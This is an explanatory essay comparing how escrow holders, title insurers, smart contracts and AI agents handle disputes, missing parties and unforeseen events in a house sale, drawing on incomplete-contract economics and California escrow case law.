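# Why transaction intermediaries keep human discretion, and what autonomous agents inherit

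## How escrow, title insurance, smart contracts and AI agents settle a transaction

Settlement is the step in a sale when money and property change hands. In a house sale, the buyer and seller rarely make that exchange directly. An intermediary collects the money and documents, checks them against written instructions and pays out when everything is in order. In most western US states the intermediary is a title or escrow company, and in some eastern states it is a lawyer, according to *I'm about to close on a real estate purchase transaction*, a guide from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The instructions leave the intermediary little freedom, but the person reading them can still hold the money longer, telephone the seller or take the matter to court.

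Smart contracts were an attempt to do without that person. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. The program holds assets and moves them automatically when coded conditions are met. More recently, companies have begun to offer AI agents, which take actions such as buying or paying with little step-by-step human direction. Whether either can replace the person depends on what the person was doing, which mostly becomes visible when the parties quarrel, someone who has to act cannot be found, or something happens that the contract does not mention.

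### The sale of a house, step by step

A buyer might buy a $400,000 house with $80,000 of their own money and a $320,000 mortgage, while the seller still owes a bank $150,000 on an earlier mortgage. An escrow holder holds the money and documents, and a title insurer checks who owns the house and insures the result. Such a sale typically takes 30 to 45 days from accepted offer to closing, according to *The Closing Process*, a guide from the American Land Title Association (ALTA), the title insurers' trade body.

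A home buyer first pays a deposit, for example $10,000, to show a serious intention to buy. This "earnest money" stays in escrow until the closing or until the parties resolve any dispute (National Association of Realtors, 2025). In escrow, a neutral party holds money or documents and releases them when the parties have met written instructions. Those instructions list the price, the inspection reports due, the fees and who pays them, and the closing date. Once buyer and seller have both signed joint instructions, neither can change them alone, according to the California Department of Real Estate's *Escrow*. The mortgage lender sends instructions too. The buyer, seller and lender are all the escrow holder's principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf an agent acts, and the holder may not favour any of them.

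The title company then does a title search, going through the public records to trace the chain of ownership and find debts attached to the house. ALTA reports that searches find problems in more than a third of home sales, including previous owners' unpaid mortgages and taxes. The escrow holder compares the findings with the instructions and refers anything unexpected to the buyer, and the seller normally has to clear it.

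The search is also the basis for title insurance, which pays if the ownership of land turns out to have a covered defect that existed when the insurer issued the policy. Unlike car insurance, which covers future accidents, a title policy has a single premium and typically covers events before its own date, according to *Title Insurance* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Nearly all mortgage lenders require a policy for the amount of their loan. The buyer can get a separate policy, which would help if, for instance, a builder whom the previous owner never paid brought a claim against the house, an example from the CFPB's *What is owner's title insurance?*.

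The seller's mortgage must be paid off before the buyer can own the house free of it, so the escrow holder asks the seller's bank for a payoff demand, a statement of the exact sum that would clear the loan. The bank is a creditor rather than a principal in the escrow, and the escrow holder has much more limited duties to it than to the buyer, the seller or the new lender.

Then the seller signs the deed, the document that transfers ownership. The buyer signs a promissory note for the $320,000 and a mortgage that lets the lender take the house if the payments stop. The buyer sends the remaining $70,000, and the lender sends the loan money.

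In California the escrow holder now audits the file and waits for the funds to clear, which can take up to ten days. The title company checks the records again for changes since its first report, and the holder asks for the deed to be recorded at the county office. The holder confirms the recording before paying $150,000 to the old bank and $250,000, less fees, to the seller. The order varies with local custom, and the CFPB describes the money going out before the deed goes to the county.

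### The same sale by smart contract

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. It is usually compared to a vending machine, which releases a snack once the buyer has put in the money and made a selection. The comparison comes from Nick Szabo, who set out the idea of smart contracts in the 1990s, and Ethereum, the blockchain on which many of them run, still uses it in its *Introduction to smart contracts*. Once a smart contract is released to the network, no user controls it. It runs as written, and by default nobody can delete it or reverse what it has done.

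For the house, the buyer and the lender would send $400,000 in digital currency to the program's address, and the seller would send a token that stands for the house. The code would contain something like this:

1. The full price has arrived.
2. The token has arrived.
3. The title is clear and the seller has made the agreed repairs.
4. The date is no later than 30 June.

If all four are true, the program sends $150,000 to the old bank, $250,000 to the seller and the token to the buyer. If 30 June passes first, it returns everything. There is no file to audit and no company whose honesty the parties must rely on. The code can also make the three transfers succeed or fail together, which an escrow officer working with bank wires and a county office cannot promise.

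The third condition is the difficult one, because nothing on the blockchain records the state of a roof. Collins explains in *Oracles* that a smart contract cannot look something up on the internet, because every computer on the network has to reach the same result from the same data and two computers might get different answers. An oracle is a service that supplies facts about the outside world, such as a price or the outcome of an event, by writing them to the blockchain. The smart contract then acts on whatever the oracle has written, right or wrong, and has nothing to act on if the oracle writes nothing. Some oracles reduce the risk by polling many reporters and taking the majority or the median, which works well for the price of a currency, but someone has to inspect a roof in person.

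The parties could also use a multisig, a blockchain account that carries out a transaction only when a set number of its key holders sign. Requiring three of five or four of seven signatures is common. The house sale might require two of three, with the buyer, the seller and a neutral outsider each holding a key. If the buyer and seller agree, they both sign and the outsider does nothing. If they disagree, the outsider decides by signing with one of them. The multisig is also a program, but it brings human discretion back into the settlement.

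A blockchain token is not a deed, either. Propy, a Miami company that combines blockchain records with ordinary title work, said in 2024 that it had registered more than 200,000 property addresses on a blockchain. Registering an address is not the same as recording a deed with the county, as Inman (2026), a real estate news service, points out, so the buyer of the $400,000 house would still want the deed. Propy has completed sales with both kinds of record in only a handful of places.

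In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, Szabo (1997) argued that cryptography could protect many relationships from breach, but only up to the "completeness of the algorithmic specification". The program protects the parties only in the situations its programmers specified.

### The same sale by AI agent

Suppose instead that the buyer tells an AI agent, "Close the purchase by 30 June, for no more than $400,000," and the agent has access to the buyer's email, documents and bank account. It would read the purchase contract, work out what has to happen, follow up on the title report, compare the closing statement with the agreed terms, remind the buyer to sign, and transfer the money itself. Because it infers the conditions from the contract and from how house sales usually work, instead of following a list, it can respond to a letter that no programmer anticipated.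 For the same reason, nobody can know in advance how it will respond.

This agent also has one principal, the buyer, whereas an escrow holder must be neutral. An AI agent working inside an escrow company is in a different position, and the technology has advanced furthest there. Propy has an "AI escrow officer" named Avery that monitors email, opens files, checks bank accounts and calls lenders. Propy says these tasks make up about 70 percent of a human officer's workload, but Inman found no independent benchmark for that figure. Inman's list of Avery's tasks does not include deciding when to release the money.

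Buyers and sellers have mostly used AI as an adviser. *A man let ChatGPT sell his home* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Robert Levine, a consultant who advises companies on AI, sold his Florida home for $954,800 with ChatGPT planning the pricing, marketing and viewings. He had to prompt it at every step, and he hired a lawyer. Homa, a start-up that wanted to let people buy without an agent, kept human agents on its team after a trial in Florida, according to *An AI-driven homebuying model is picking up steam* (Real Estate News, 2025). Buyers seem ambivalent. In surveys collected in *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role* (Han, 2026), 53 percent would buy a home with no human involved, but only 25 percent felt very comfortable closing alone.

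### Where the sale can fail

When a sale goes to plan, as it has so far, the three methods differ mainly in speed and cost. They differ more when something goes wrong, and three kinds of problem matter here.

In one case, the buyer and seller dispute whether the seller has done what the contract requires. An inspector finds a leak, and the seller agrees in writing to "repair the roof" before closing. The seller has it patched, but the buyer expected new tiles and wants $9,000 off the price. Both parties are present, and the contract has a clause on the repair, but they disagree about whether a patch satisfies it.

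When a party to a sale is missing, there may be no dispute. Suppose the title search finds a $20,000 mortgage that a previous owner took out in 1988. The owner probably repaid it, but nobody filed a release, and the lender went out of business long ago. The buyer, seller and new lender all want the old mortgage off the record, but the one party whose signature would remove it cannot be found.

The last is an unforeseen state, a situation that the written terms do not address. Suppose the house burns down two days before closing. The money is in escrow, the deed is signed and the title is clean, so every listed condition is met, but none of them requires the house to be standing. Real purchase contracts often say who bears the risk of fire, and lenders ask for proof of insurance. But no contract covers every event, and the fire here represents any event the contract left out.

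### Hold, refer, interpret, override

An intermediary's discretion is its authority to choose an action that the written instructions do not dictate. Discretion takes four forms. The intermediary can hold the money or documents while something remains unsettled, or refer the question to someone else, such as the principals, a lawyer or a court. It can also interpret an unclear instruction and act on that reading, or override a clear one to avoid a bad result.

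An escrow holder normally has the first two but not the last. The California Department of Real Estate says the holder must not exercise "discretionary authority" at all, but it uses the term in a narrower sense, to mean deciding in the principals' place. The same document says the holder must tell the principals about important new facts, such as a fire, and ask for instructions. It also allows the holder to start an interpleader, a procedure in which someone holding disputed property hands it to a court and lets the rival claimants argue over it there. In the quarrel over the roof, the holder has no authority to find that the seller has failed to perform, but it can wait or refer the dispute to a court.

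Interpretation is the doubtful case. Some of it is unavoidable, since someone has to judge whether a document satisfies a condition, but the industry tries to limit it. First American's *Escrow, closing, and settlement* (2026), a title insurer's advice to its agents, tells them to check that instructions are clear, request missing ones from the lender in writing, and stay out of decisions with legal consequences.

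An escrow holder's power to withhold a payment is also narrower than it looks. In 1994 John Furnish, a Californian, borrowed $425,000 from Talbert Financial, which transferred the loan to Summit Financial Holdings. When Furnish refinanced a year later, the title company acting as escrow holder knew of the transfer from its own title report, but it followed its instructions and paid Talbert. Summit never received the money and sued. In *Summit Financial Holdings, Ltd. v. Continental Lawyers Title Co.* (2002), the California Supreme Court sided with the title company. It held that an escrow holder must comply strictly with its principals' instructions and, absent clear evidence of fraud, need do no more. The title company owed no duty to Summit, which was not a party to the escrow. The court also disapproved an earlier ruling that a holder with notice of such a transfer had to delay payment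 until it identified the right payee. One justice added that a borrower who ended up paying twice might still have a claim. A human intermediary can therefore act properly in sending a payment that it knows may be going to the wrong party.

A title insurer has more discretion because it is risking its own money. It can refuse to issue a policy until someone clears the 1988 mortgage, or judge the risk small and insure the house anyway. A smart contract has only the discretion its authors built in, such as a waiting period or a multisig. An AI agent can do all four things, but the instruction "close the purchase" does not establish whether it is authorised to do them.

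| | The roof repair | The vanished lender | The fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow holder | How long can the money wait if neither side gives way? | Who can sign for a company that no longer exists? | What if the principals give conflicting instructions? |
| Title insurer | Does a policy on ownership help with a leak? | Will the insurer take on the risk of the old mortgage? | Does a policy on ownership help with a burnt house? |
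| Smart contract | Who reports to the program whether the roof is repaired? | Where does the money go if nobody controls the address? | Does any coded condition cover the loss of the house? |
| AI agent | Does it wait, or pick a reading of "repair" and pay? | Does it ask the buyer, or guess? | Does it find out in time, and does it still close? |

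## Why no contract covers every case

The purchase contract could have settled some of the questions about the roof, the vanished lender and the fire in advance. A lawyer could add clauses on tiles and defunct lenders, but the next buyer and seller would still disagree about something the contract did not cover. Economists call an agreement that does not say what should happen in every possible situation an incomplete contract. They have studied such contracts closely since the 1980s, partly to learn why the gaps persist and who gets to fill them.

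### Where the gaps come from

Nobody can write a clause for an event they haven't thought of. Even when people foresee an event, drafting a clause for it can cost more than the protection is worth. Suppose an old mine runs near the house, and a lawyer would charge $400 for a clause on what happens if the ground sinks before closing. If the chance is one in 10,000 and the loss would be $50,000, the clause protects against an average loss of $5. Standard forms spread the cost of a clause over thousands of sales, so a purchase contract is more likely to cover fire than old mines.

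The economist Eric Maskin discusses both reasons in a short paper, *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), along with a third, that a court may be unable to establish the facts on which a clause depends. He accepts that drafting costs are real but sets them aside because economists have no agreed way to measure them.

People also leave terms vague on purpose. The buyer and seller could sign that week because they agreed only to "repair the roof", whereas an argument about patches and tiles might have ended the sale. A loose word such as "reasonable" also lets a judge later use information that nobody had at the signing, though it makes the ruling somewhat harder to predict. Lawyers discuss this tradeoff as the choice between rules and standards.

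### What both sides know and a court does not

A fact is observable if the parties can see it. It is verifiable if someone can prove it to an outside enforcer, such as a court. Rubinstein and Wolinsky trace the distinction to Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), which started much of the modern theory. If the buyer and seller both watched the roofer patch the leak with leftover felt, they both know the quality of the work. A judge a year later has only the patched roof and two conflicting accounts to go on, so the quality was observable but not verifiable.

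*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) retells a well-known American case. The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season plus two cents a salmon, and took them by ship to its cannery at Pyramid Harbor in Alaska. Once there, the fishermen refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents. The company agreed, and the fishermen later sued for the money. The trial court sided with them, reasoning that the company would not have agreed under duress. In 1902 the appeals court reversed, because the fishermen had given nothing new in return for the raise.

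A century later, the law professor Debora Threedy reexamined the facts and found support for two explanations. The fishermen may reasonably have thought the company's nets were inadequate, which would make the raise a fair response to a worse job. They also seem to have discovered on arrival that other crews earned double, which looks more like taking advantage of a company that had no time to replace them. The people at Pyramid Harbor may well have known which explanation was right, but they could not prove it to either court.

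A smart contract is also an outside enforcer, but it can verify far fewer facts than a judge can. A judge can question the roofer, have the roof inspected and decide which witness to believe. The contract can verify that $400,000 arrived on 12 June more reliably than a court working from bank statements, but it has to rely on an oracle's report for anything about the roof.

### The hold-up problem

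Facts that nobody can prove would matter less if the parties could bargain fairly when a gap appeared, but one of them has often spent money by then. Suppose the new owner of the house wants a shutter for an odd-shaped window. The shutter would be worth $100 to the owner and $20 to anyone else, and a joiner would have to spend $70 to make it, so making it creates a gain of $30.

Suppose also that they leave the price until the shutter is ready. By then the joiner has spent the $70. If the two cannot agree, the joiner sells the shutter elsewhere for $20 and the owner has a bare window. Agreement therefore adds $80 to their combined total. If they split that evenly, the joiner gets $20 plus $40, or $60, which is $10 less than the shutter cost. A joiner who foresees this won't start work, and the $30 gain is lost even though both wanted the shutter and neither lied or broke a promise. Economists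 call this the hold-up problem.

The obvious cure is to fix the price before the joiner starts. At $85, each side gains $15. The price must hold even if one side tries to renegotiate it, and a 1988 model by Oliver Hart and John Moore, which Holden and Malani summarise, shows how it can. Each side may send the other a letter proposing new prices, but the court enforces the old price unless one party produces a letter that the other wrote. If the owner writes to offer $60, the joiner has no reason to produce the letter, so he delivers the shutter and collects $85.

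This works because a court can check that a shutter arrived, but it fails when the court cannot check what kind of shutter it was. Suppose the joiner could spend $30 to make a shutter from cheap wood that will warp within a year, and that this shutter is worth $40 to the owner. The joiner and the owner can tell the difference, but no judge could. At a locked price of $85, the joiner earns $55 from the bad shutter and $15 from the good one. The owner expects to pay $85 for a shutter worth $40, and so refuses to sign.

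The owner might ask for a clause allowing the return of any bad shutter. If the owner decides which shutters are bad, the owner can call a good one bad, send it back and offer $60 for it, and the joiner again loses $10. If the joiner decides, the owner has no protection. A smart contract that released the $85 when the courier recorded a delivery would solve neither problem, since the courier would record the same delivery for a good shutter or a bad one.

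### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart argued that when a contract cannot specify every decision, it matters who makes the ones it leaves open. They divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual control rights, which are the rights to decide everything else. In their theory, owning a thing means holding the residual control rights over it.

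Their simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells unexpectedly well and the publisher wants another run, which the contract does not mention. The owner of the press decides whether to print it. The printer will probably agree, since the run would be profitable, but can charge more than if the publisher had owned the press.

Another example is a power station beside a coal mine. The coal might contain many impurities, too many to list in a contract, and the one that turns out to matter is ash. If the power station owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig where there is less ash. If the mine owns the power station, it can have the boiler altered to burn ashy coal. A clause that let the power station choose where to dig would settle this case, but buying all the remaining rights at once is cheaper than writing a similar clause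 for every other aspect of the business that might matter.

Ownership has a cost, too, because one side's control is the other side's loss of it. Grossman and Hart set this out in a model with two dates. At the first date two managers sign a contract and each invests in the relationship, in ways that no court could check. At the second date they learn what needs doing. If they cannot agree, the owner of each asset decides how to use it. They always do agree, since bargaining is free in the model and both know all the facts, and they split the gain from agreeing equally. Each manager therefore receives

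*payoff = result without agreement + ½ × (joint gain from agreeing).*

A manager deciding how much to invest gives half the weight to the result without agreement, even though that result never happens. The joiner's $60 is likewise half of $20 plus half of $100. Changing who owns what changes the result without agreement, and so changes who is willing to invest. The best owner is usually the person whose investment depends most on the open decisions. In the model, all the waste is in the investments and none is in the bargaining, so it does not cover a quarrel over a roof that delays a closing by a month.

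Hart returned to the subject with John Moore in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), which narrows residual control to the power to exclude others from using an asset. Their example is a yacht on which a chef could cook for a wealthy customer. The chef must first spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is useless anywhere else, and the meals would be worth 240 to the customer. The skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs agreement from both the skipper and the customer. A three-way split gives the chef 80, less than the 100 spent, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can ignore the skipper, and a two-way split gives the chef 120, which is enough to justify learning it. Ownership by the chef would work equally well. The customer becomes the best owner once the skipper can also invest, for example by spending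 100 on learning the history of the islands, which would add another 240 to the value of the trip. If the chef or the skipper owned the yacht, the other would face a three-way split and not invest. If the customer owns it, both invest, although the customer invests nothing.

They then imagined the yacht in two parts, with the chef owning the galley and the skipper the hull. Neither part is any use alone, so each owner can block the other, and they do better if one person owns both. Escrow deliberately gives two people the same power to block each other, since both must sign to change the instructions for the money. That protects each from the other, but in the quarrel over the $9,000 for the roof, it also lets the buyer and seller each refuse to sign until the other gives way. A court, or the neutral outsider with the third key in a multisig, is useful partly because it can end this kind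 of deadlock.

An escrow holder can keep both principals from the money but, unlike an owner, has no right to use it for its own purposes. When the instructions have a gap, the residual right to decide what happens returns to the principals jointly or, if they cannot agree, passes to a judge. In an unalterable smart contract, nobody holds this right. The programmers exercised it when they chose the code's default behavior, before they knew what the gap would be.

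### Maskin and Tirole's objection

If people need residual rights only because they cannot describe the future, a contract that worked without descriptions would make those rights unnecessary. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that such contracts are possible. They reasoned that people care about events only because of what they gain or lose by them, so the parties can write a contract in terms of gains and losses and fill in the physical details once they know what has happened. The owner and joiner can agree on a price for a shutter worth $100 and a price for one worth $40 without listing the ways in which wood can go wrong.

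The difficulty is that no court can see what the shutter is worth. Maskin describes a procedure for getting the parties to tell the truth about it, which builds on earlier work by John Moore and Rafael Repullo. With figures chosen to suit the shutter, it might run as follows:

1. The owner announces that the shutter is worth $100, and pays $85, or that it is worth $40, and pays $25.
2. The joiner accepts the announcement or challenges it. A challenged owner immediately pays the joiner a fine of $50.
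3. The challenged owner then chooses between keeping the shutter for $60 and giving it back for nothing.
4. If the owner keeps it, the challenge has succeeded and the matter ends. If the owner gives it back, the challenge has failed, and the joiner pays a fine of $100 to an outsider.

An owner with a good shutter would like to announce $40 and pay only $25, but the joiner would challenge. The owner would then pay $60 to keep the shutter, since it is worth $100, and would end up $10 worse off after the fine. Telling the truth would have left the owner $15 better off. The joiner would collect $110 by challenging, rather than $25, so the threat to challenge is real.

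An owner with a bad shutter can safely announce $40. If challenged, the owner would return the shutter rather than pay $60 for it, and the joiner would gain $50 but lose $100, so the joiner doesn't challenge an honest owner. The joiner expects to receive $85 for a good shutter that costs $70 to make and $25 for a bad one that costs $30, and so makes the good one. The court only has to check that people announced, chose and paid as the contract required, without examining the wood.

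Maskin and Tirole proved a general result of this kind, which they call an irrelevance theorem. If the parties can put probabilities on their possible future gains and losses, and can commit not to renegotiate, then being unable to describe future events does not leave them worse off in the class of models normally used in incomplete contract theory. Maskin stresses that unverifiable facts can still cause losses, so the theorem does not imply that the parties can always do as well as if every fact were provable. Maskin and Tirole also give examples outside the usual models in which being unable to describe future events does matter.

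The procedure depends heavily on the promise not to renegotiate. The $100 fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because an owner who stood to receive it would make every challenge fail. But just before the joiner pays, both the joiner and the owner would rather split the money than give it to the outsider. The owner would get $50 from an equal split, which is more than the $40 a lying owner gains by keeping the good shutter. An owner who expects that split will therefore give the shutter back, and a justified challenge will fail. In 1999, Ilya Segal and, in a separate paper, Hart and Moore built models with so many possible states that such procedures did no better than having no contract once the parties could renegotiate.

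Maskin proposed a version for people who dislike risk. It replaces the $100 fine with a lottery between the joiner and the owner. A joiner whose challenge fails is equally likely to pay the owner a very large sum or receive one from the owner. The owner gains nothing on average and has no reason to bring the lottery about, but the joiner dreads it. The draw has to happen before anyone can call it off, so Maskin suggests having a computer make it the instant the owner presses a key.

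Much of the disagreement is about how rational the parties are. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes a tension between assuming that parties are rational and assuming that contracts are costly to write, since people who can calculate the consequences of every investment ought to be able to write better contracts. Grossman and Hart had tried to resolve this in a footnote, arguing that a manager may know roughly how much a special service will be worth in an emergency without knowing which service it will be, so a contract would have to describe a different service for each emergency. That explains why a contract listing every service would be long, but Maskin and Tirole's contracts do not need the list. Maskin concedes that real people may be unable to forecast their gains and losses as his procedure requires, and thinks limited rationality may better explain the gaps. That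 seems right for an ordinary house sale, where a buyer who could not have imagined the fire could not have put a probability on its cost either.

### Small doubts and angry people

The procedure also needs the owner and joiner to agree on what they have both seen. Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Holden, Takashi Kunimoto and Olivier Tercieux examined this condition in 2012. As Holden and Malani summarise the result, each side may have a good but slightly imprecise impression of the value, so they can honestly differ. In three-stage procedures like the one for the shutter, even a tiny amount of such doubt means that telling the truth is no longer an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Simpler two-stage procedures can still produce the right result, but they can also produce bad ones.

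The shutter example roughly shows why. Suppose everyone expects owners to tell the truth. The joiner thinks he has made a good shutter, but the owner announces $40. The joiner should then conclude that the owner has seen a fault and will give the shutter back if challenged, which would cost the joiner the $100 fine. So he does not challenge. But then an owner with a good shutter can also announce $40 without being challenged, so people can no longer expect owners to tell the truth. If the joiner had been certain the shutter was good, he would have known the owner was lying.

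A mathematical result about tiny doubts may not describe what people do. Aghion, Ernst Fehr, Holden and Tom Wilkening tested procedures of this type in a laboratory. Holden and Malani report that the procedures did worse in proportion to how much the participants' information differed. Small doubts did limited damage, although the procedures never produced complete honesty.

In 2021 Fehr, Michael Powell and Wilkening reported a problem that has more to do with anger than information. Participants who had to pay a large fine retaliated, even when the other person had been right to challenge them. An owner caught lying about the shutter can retaliate at step 3 by giving up a $40 gain to make the joiner pay $100. A joiner who fears this will let the lie pass. A redesigned procedure that allowed for the desire to retaliate worked much better. This supports Maskin and Tirole's general idea, but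 it also means the fines have to suit the people who will face them.

### Can a blockchain make the promise stick?

Holden and Malani think smart contracts can supply the commitment that such procedures lack. Holden is an economist who co-wrote the 2012 paper on small doubts, and Malani is a law professor. Both disclose that they had consulted for a blockchain start-up.

Their example uses invented figures for Apple, the phone maker, and Corning, its glass supplier. A pane is worth $32 to Apple, or $40 if Apple spends $5 on a phone that makes better use of strong glass. It costs Corning $16 to make, or $10 if Corning spends $5 on its process. Both investments are worthwhile, and together they raise the joint gain, net of what the companies spend on them, from $16 to $20. If the companies renegotiate the price after investing and split the difference, Apple keeps $4 of its extra $8 and Corning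 $3 of its $6. Neither would recover its $5, so neither invests.

The remedy comes from a 1994 paper by Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey. The contract gives Corning the right to insist on a default trade, a five-in-six chance of supplying the pane for a payment of $23.33. Apple gets the right to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Corning's default becomes $5 more valuable if it cuts its costs, which just repays the investment. Apple only has to offer Corning what the default is worth and keeps everything else, including the full $8, so both companies invest. In this example, a fixed price that nobody could reopen would work equally well, because the pane is always worth more than it costs. The more elaborate contract is useful when the parties may later need to change the amount they trade.

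Either way, Apple's first offer is final only if Apple cannot make a second after Corning rejects it. The companies could agree on a heavy penalty for a second offer, but American courts dislike penalties that exceed the actual loss, and the companies might agree between themselves to ignore it. Holden and Malani would therefore put the penalty in a smart contract. If Apple breaks the rules, the program sends Apple's money to random accounts and publishes the keys, so anyone quick enough can take it. No judge could get it back. If a judge ordered Corning to compensate Apple instead, the program could add the same amount to the penalty.

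This addresses little more than the weak point in the shutter contract, which is that the joiner and owner would rather share the $100 than lose it. Holden and Malani acknowledge that their proposal cannot remove the problem of small doubts. The program would also have to detect a second offer. They suggest giving it access to the companies' messages and bank accounts, but admit that it might miss a conversation in person. An executive who sent a draft offer by mistake would be bound by it. Holden and Malani advise locking a contract completely only if the parties expect to lose more from hold-up than from inflexibility.

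Another of their examples shows the drawback of that inflexibility. A seller promises to deliver a widget on Friday for $100, or pay $150 if it fails to. On Tuesday a hurricane destroys its factory. A court might excuse the seller, reasoning that the parties would have agreed to an exception if they had thought of one, or it might enforce the $150 payment as written. Holden and Malani count this uncertainty as a cost because the parties have to allow for it in the price, and they argue that a program would be more predictable because it applies the terms literally. The parties could write the exception into the code or adopt a standard set of exceptions, but someone would have to write that set, and it would have gaps too.

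The economist Joshua Gans is more cautious. Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, argues that code can record every term of an agreement but cannot determine whether the event that triggers a term has happened. He separates the cost of monitoring, which a party pays to find out for itself whether the other has performed, from the cost of verification, which a party pays to prove it to someone else. Both affect whether a contract is worth signing. Suppose it costs the owner $5 to inspect the shutter and the joiner $10 to prove that he did the work, and that a joiner caught without proof pays $110. Sending something worthless saves the joiner $70. He does the work only if

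*70 < (chance of inspection) × (110 − 10).*

The owner must therefore inspect more than 70 percent of the time, at an average cost of at least $3.50. If proof cost the joiner more than $40, even inspecting every time would not be enough, and the two would have to agree on a larger penalty or give up the deal. Gans thinks blockchains can make monitoring cheaper, but he finds nothing in the technology itself that makes proof cheaper, and he warns that digital documents may be easier to fake than paper ones. The right party must also hold the proof. If only the owner can show that the shutter is sound, and doing so releases the owner's money to the joiner, the owner will keep quiet.

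Gans's example is a sale between two countries, where neither side can afford to sue. A program can hold the buyer's money and release it when the courier records a delivery, which protects an honest seller from a buyer who would not pay. It does not protect the buyer from poor goods, because sensors cannot test most products. Gans proposes his own version of the announce-and-challenge procedure, in which a smart contract holds deposits from both sides, and compares it to a shop's no-questions-asked return policy. He therefore accepts much of what Holden and Malani propose. But he relies on the program to hold and pay out money, and doubts that it could stop two companies from renegotiating when enough is at stake for them to go to court.

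Artificial intelligence might do the judging instead. Gans considers a system that would use sensor readings and other records to estimate how likely it was that the seller had performed, and pay if the likelihood was high enough. He also discusses a proposal by the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett for "self-driving contracts", in which the parties state their aims and an AI system fills the gaps as it learns more, much as a court or mediator would. The parties would not have to describe every event, but they would still have to describe their aims, and developers face a similar difficulty when they specify what to reward an AI system for. The system would also, in effect, hold the residual control rights, since it would decide whatever the parties had left open.

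Howell and Potgieter (2021), in *Uncertainty and dispute resolution for blockchain and smart contract institutions*, are the most sceptical. They argue that smart contracts require enough certainty and foresight for the contract to be complete, and that limits on information, human understanding and communication rule this out. They looked at Kleros, an automated system for settling disputes on a blockchain, and still found the case for replacing courts and arbitrators weak. They expect smart contracts to work alongside the older institutions, and to compare worst with ordinary contracts when the transaction is complex or unusual, a lot of money is at risk, or a long time passes between agreement and performance. The purchase of a $400,000 house with an old mortgage on the record meets all of these conditions except perhaps the last, since it closes within weeks. A transfer between two digital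 currencies, which a program can complete in a single step using only its own records, meets none of them.

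## How disputes are settled when a third party or a program holds the money

Suppose the house sale falls apart over the roof. The buyer thinks a patch is not a repair and refuses to close. The seller points out that the roof no longer leaks. Each thinks the contract supports them and writes to the escrow holder demanding the $10,000 deposit.

### Why the escrow holder doesn't pick a winner

An escrow officer may not act on a guess about who is right, even though one who has handled hundreds of sales could probably make a good one. According to the California Department of Real Estate, the escrow holder may not mediate or arbitrate between its principals or give them legal advice, and must suggest that they see a lawyer if they disagree. It cannot accept a repair that the seller finishes after the deadline in the instructions. Neither of the two letters about the deposit counts as an instruction,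 because the buyer and seller must both sign any change.

The reasons for this strictness are clearest in a ruling that the Summit court disapproved, *Kirby v. Palos Verdes Escrow Co.* (1986). A couple named Pierce bought property with a short-term loan from Universal Financial, which then transferred the loan to the Kirbys. When the Pierces' long-term loan arrived, Universal asked the escrow company for repayment. The Pierces approved it orally, the escrow company paid Universal, and the Kirbys never received the money. A California appeal court held the escrow company liable. It reasoned that notice of the transfer amounted to a new instruction that conflicted with the Pierces' instruction, so the escrow company should have kept the money until it knew whom to pay.

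The California Supreme Court refused to make an escrow holder honor a transfer of rights to the money between two outsiders, because that would let strangers change the escrow instructions. The holder must honor a principal's transfer of its own right to the money, since the principal was entitled to give instructions. The court also thought that exposing holders to conflicting obligations would undermine a valuable business procedure. A holder that had to answer to everyone with a possible claim could hardly ever pay anyone safely.

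Summit bore the loss under that rule. Furnish, the borrower, went bankrupt in 1997. The bankruptcy court found that nobody had properly notified him that Talbert had transferred his loan to Summit, so his payment to Talbert had cleared the debt and Summit had no claim on what remained from the sale of his property. Summit could not recover from the title company either. The Supreme Court attributed the loss to Talbert, which had broken its agreement to pass the money on. Justice Werdegar, writing separately, noted that the escrow agent or the new lender, rather than the borrower, typically drafts the instructions that the escrow holder follows so strictly.

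A holder that follows its instructions can still be liable for negligence. Talkov Law's *Escrows Can Be Negligent, Even While Following Escrow Instructions* cites a 1977 California decision, *Diaz v. United California Bank*, under which the holder must also use reasonable skill and ordinary diligence. A holder who pays the right person but carelessly sends the money to the wrong account could be liable. The duty governs how well the holder does its job and gives it no authority to decide what counts as a repair.

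### When the two sides send different demands

California law gives home buyers and sellers a reason to settle deposit disputes themselves. Section 1057.3 of the state's Civil Code, which appears in Counsel Stack's *California § 1057.3*, gives the other party 30 days after a written demand to sign the papers that release a deposit. Someone who refuses without a good-faith dispute owes the depositor the money withheld, legal fees and a penalty of three times the deposit, up to $1,000. A seller who wrongly held up a $10,000 deposit would therefore owe a $1,000 penalty. The section covers homes with one to four units, at least one of which the buyer intends to live in.

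The penalty applies only if the person refusing had no reasonable belief that they were entitled to the money. A seller who patched the roof and stopped the leak could well have believed that reasonably. The law therefore deters sellers who have no argument, but does little when both sides have one. According to *A mutual demand*, from the California real estate journal firsttuesday, the escrow company deposits the money with a court if 30 days pass without joint instructions.

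Even a minor dispute can end with the escrow holder suing both sides. Lawyers Title Company's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion to Discharge* (2022), which asks a judge to release the company from such a case, describes how this happened. In September 2021 a buyer deposited $24,000 on a home in South San Francisco, and the parties later abandoned the sale. In May 2022 the company, which held the deposit, asked both sides for joint instructions. The buyer proposed taking back $19,000 and leaving the sellers $5,000, but the sellers did not answer. The company asked again in June, and neither side replied. In August it sued both sides and paid the $24,000 to the court. One line of the motion seeks release from liability over "death benefit proceeds", which looks like a leftover from a life insurance case and suggests that such motions are routine.

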